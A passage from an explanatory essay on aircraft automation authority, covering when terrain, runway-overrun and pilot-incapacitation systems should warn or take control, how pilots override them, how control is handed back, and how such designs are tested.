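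A takeover can also be set to trigger at a smaller clearance than a warning. A Garmin manual on ManualsOnline describes a terrain system that alerts if level flight would bring the aircraft within 700 feet of the ground en route, but only within 150 feet on approach. EASA's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.010 Required Functions and Interfaces* (2013) recommends reducing the clearance close to the runway to limit nuisance alerts. The system could delay a takeover, as Auto GCAS does, until the escape path is about to touch the ground.

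Sometimes the automation only has to complete an action the pilot has started. In the crash near Cali, for example, the crew responded to the warning but left the speed brakes out. Inagaki proposes retracting the speed brakes automatically when a pilot applies maximum thrust, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust with them out. The system would need only reliable readings of two control positions, not a terrain map. Most arguments against giving a machine authority are weak here, because the system would be carrying out the pilot's latest decision.

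### When sensors are good enough to warn but not to act

The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2012) classifies a false terrain warning caused by a computer malfunction as a major failure, and the FAA (2017) kept that classification for the two main classes of equipment. Under a 2003 EASA standard, such false warnings should occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. An airline that flies three million hours a year could have almost 30 of them in that time and still meet the standard.

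Pilots can tolerate that many false warnings, but the same rate of unwanted pull-ups would be much more serious. If one could be catastrophic, the system would have to meet the far stricter target for catastrophic failures. The 2003 standard also let manufacturers leave false altitude, terrain and airport data out of this assessment, and EASA kept the exclusion in 2007. Designers of an automatic takeover could not reasonably leave out such errors, because the system would move the controls in response to bad data.

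In recent years, false GPS signals broadcast near conflict zones have set off terrain warnings on airliners at cruising altitude, where a hard pull-up could bring the aircraft close to a stall. A radio altimeter provides a simple cross-check. If the map shows ground just below the aircraft but the altimeter detects nothing within its range, the computer should not take over, though it could still warn the crew that the map and altimeter don't match.

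### Runway overruns

An aircraft that lands too fast or too far down the runway may run off the end. Before touchdown, the tests favour a warning, because the computer can calculate where the aircraft will land but cannot yet measure how well the tyres will grip. If an aircraft touches down at 140 knots and slows by 10 feet per second every second, it needs about 2,800 feet to stop. On a slippery runway that halves its braking, it needs about 5,600 feet.

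The pilot may have heard a recent report on braking conditions, or may have a good reason to land anyway, such as a fire on board. An automatic go-around would then send a burning aircraft back into the air. The machine should warn the crew that the runway is too short and let them decide.

After touchdown, the tests favour automatic action. The aircraft can measure how quickly it is slowing, and each second of delay initially uses about 230 feet of runway. Unneeded maximum braking may overheat the brakes or leave the aircraft stopped in front of another about to land, but it is much less dangerous than an unneeded go-around.

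Airbus's runway overrun protection warns the crew in the air. On the ground, it applies maximum braking if the automatic brakes are on, or prompts the pilot to apply maximum braking if the pilot is braking by foot. Any such system must also release the brakes at once if the pilot decides to take off again.

### An unresponsive pilot

When a pilot stops responding, how long the automation can wait before taking over depends on the cause. If the pilot faints during a stable cruise, the autopilot can keep flying for many minutes, so the system should first prompt the pilot for a response, then sound a louder alert, and take over only if nobody answers. If the cabin loses pressure at high altitude, the pilot may no longer be able to act after half a minute, so the system should begin an emergency descent quickly. The decision to land can wait much longer.

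The main sensor problem is that a pilot who doesn't respond to a prompt may be busy or may not have heard it, rather than being incapacitated. If an alert pilot misses 1 prompt in 100, and the misses are independent, the pilot will miss three in a row only one time in a million. But a broken headset could block all three if they are sounds, so the machine should use a sound, a light and a vibration instead of repeating one signal.

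Once the machine takes over, its message to controllers should describe what it has detected. "No response from pilot" would be accurate even if the pilot were conscious, unlike the incapacitation message that Garmin Autoland sent from the King Air. A conscious pilot should be able to cancel the takeover with one action that an unconscious pilot slumped against the stick could not trigger.

### Designing the override

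Transport Canada advises designers to consider whether it is safer for a pilot to override a system while it stays engaged or to disengage it. Designers can build an override in three main ways, each suited to different hazards.

Overriding the automation by applying extra force is quick because the pilot's hands are already on the controls. This method suits a system that resists the pilot's input, such as a soft limit. It is riskier when the machine is flying a manoeuvre, because a startled pilot may push the wrong way, or the pilot and autopilot may keep opposing each other, as they did at Nagoya.

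A button on the stick requires a more deliberate action and can stop the automation completely. It suits a terrain escape or an automatic landing.

A time limit lets the pilot veto an action before it begins. This works well for an unresponsive pilot but badly when there is no time to spare. In the terrain example, the 11 seconds between the warning and the takeover already serve as a veto period. Waiting another 10 seconds would delay the takeover until 9 seconds before impact, too late to clear the ridge.

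Designers also have to decide whether pilots can reject a takeover in advance. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* requires that pilots be able to disengage an autopilot while it is flying an RA, but not be able to disable the automatic response beforehand while TCAS continues to issue RAs. Otherwise, the other aircraft might coordinate its manoeuvre with an RA that the crew had already decided to ignore. Pilots who do not want RAs can switch TCAS to traffic advisories only.

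### Announcing a takeover and handing back control

When there is no time for the pilot to approve an action, the automation can still announce it. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, adds a level 6.5 to Sheridan's scale for this purpose, in which the computer tells the person what it is going to do and then does it without waiting for an answer. A short message such as "Terrain, climbing" would give both the hazard and the action.

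The display also has to make the manoeuvre easy to check. The SESAR Joint Undertaking requires a distinct label when the autopilot is flying an RA, so that pilots do not confuse the manoeuvre with an ordinary climb or descent. In Airbus's trials, a vertical speed needle exactly on the edge of the safe green area could mislead pilots, so the autopilot aims slightly inside that area on most RAs that require a climb or descent.

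The machine should also alert pilots when it cannot carry out a planned maneuver. Inagaki describes a 1994 test flight at Toulouse in which an Airbus A330's autopilot had calculated how to level off at 2,000 feet from a climb of 6,000 feet per minute with both engines working. The crew then reduced one engine to idle to simulate a failure, which cut the possible climb rate to 2,000 feet per minute. The autopilot kept raising the nose to follow the original plan, and the pitch reached 31.6 degrees. The captain disconnected the autopilot too late to prevent a crash. A message that the planned climb was no longer possible might have helped the pilots understand what was happening, and a pitch limit in that mode would have been safer still.

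Handing control back to the pilot needs as much care. *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (Geiselman, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) compares a sudden autopilot disconnection to a pilot throwing up their hands and blurting "Your plane!" It recommends that the autopilot warn pilots before it disconnects and transfer control only when a pilot acknowledges it, as happens when one pilot hands over to another. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a US Army review, also recommends clear signals about when and why control is being transferred.

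After an emergency manoeuvre, a good handover would work as follows:

1. The machine steadies the aircraft on a safe path.
2. It announces that the danger has passed and shows the current thrust, trim and target altitude.
3. The pilot takes the controls and acknowledges the transfer.
4. The machine lets go. If nobody acknowledges, it keeps flying and treats the pilot as unresponsive.

An autopilot can wait for the pilots to take over only if it can still fly safely. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot had lost reliable airspeed data and could not have continued normally during the wait. Designers could give autopilots a simpler mode for such cases, which holds pitch and thrust for a few seconds while the pilots prepare to take over. An emergency can also end without an announcement. For example, a stall warning can cancel a TCAS resolution advisory before TCAS gives the "clear of conflict"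 message, so the SESAR Joint Undertaking requires the autopilot to behave predictably in that case too.

### Testing the design

Tests should cover the whole system, including the pilots. Designers can begin with sensor faults that make readings freeze, drift slowly, jump briefly, or agree with each other while being wrong. The simulator should reproduce every alert that each fault would cause, which Boeing did not do when it tested MCAS.

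Flight tests can then check each function separately. EASA's *TAWS installations testing guidance material* describes a test in which a pilot flies a normal three-degree descent until an alert sounds because the aircraft is too low for its distance from the runway. The area should be fairly flat so that the look-ahead terrain warning does not sound instead.

Simulator trials should use crews of ordinary airline pilots who do not know which emergency is coming, or whether there will be one. Researchers can randomly assign them to a system that only warns, one that only acts, or one that warns and then acts. Some trials should leave out an expected alert. Inagaki describes an experiment in which 20 students used a simulated cruise control that alerted them when they needed to brake. After seven trials with correct alerts, the system failed to give one, and the students responded significantly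 later. Pilots may come to depend on automatic takeovers in the same way.

Researchers should count at least three kinds of error:

- The system did not act when it was needed.
- It acted when there was no danger.
- It acted when the pilot was already responding correctly.

Inagaki and Sheridan treat the third case separately because it may do little harm. For example, automatic braking may only slightly strengthen the driver's own braking. In an aircraft, the harm could be greater if the machine chose a different escape maneuver from the pilot's.

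Engineers can get good evidence on unwanted activations by running the software in the background on real flights. To be 95% confident that it would act unnecessarily on fewer than 1 flight in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 flights without an unwanted activation. An airline with 1,000 flights a day could complete these in ten months. To measure missed activations, engineers would have to recreate past accidents and simulate other emergencies.

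Tests should also allow for pilots who reject the system and aircraft that do not have it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's simulations included both crews who opted out and fleets in which only half of the aircraft had an autopilot that could fly resolution advisories. To reduce collision risk in every case, an autopilot needed an acceleration of at least 0.15g if it responded within three seconds, 0.20g if it took four, and 0.30g if it took five. A faster autopilot can therefore safely use a gentler manoeuvre, which is more comfortable for passengers.

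### Where the three views would still differ

People can agree on all these measurements and still choose different designs. For an engine failure near V1, a designer who wants pilots to always have final authority would display "Go" or "Abort" and leave the throttles to the captain. The captain may have seen another aircraft on the runway or felt jammed controls, which engine sensors would not detect.

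Someone who favours takeovers in a few defined emergencies might let the computer decide only in the last second or so before V1, and only if several sensors confirmed the failure. Someone who wants machines to gain authority as they improve might start with the same design and extend it to lower speeds as the sensors got better.

Better data on false alerts and hesitant pilots would narrow this disagreement, but it would not show how often pilots will face emergencies that nobody thought to include in the tests. A designer who expects many such emergencies has good reason to keep the pilot in charge, even if the computer outperforms pilots in every test.

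There is also disagreement about whether pilots should be able to override a terrain takeover. Supporters of pilot authority would let the pilot cancel the escape maneuver at any time, in case the map is wrong. Supporters of growing machine authority might block the override for the last few seconds, when a pilot who objects is more likely to be disoriented than right. Blocking it would be hard to justify while the computer relies on a single source for its position, because an alert pilot in clear weather might see no mountain ahead.
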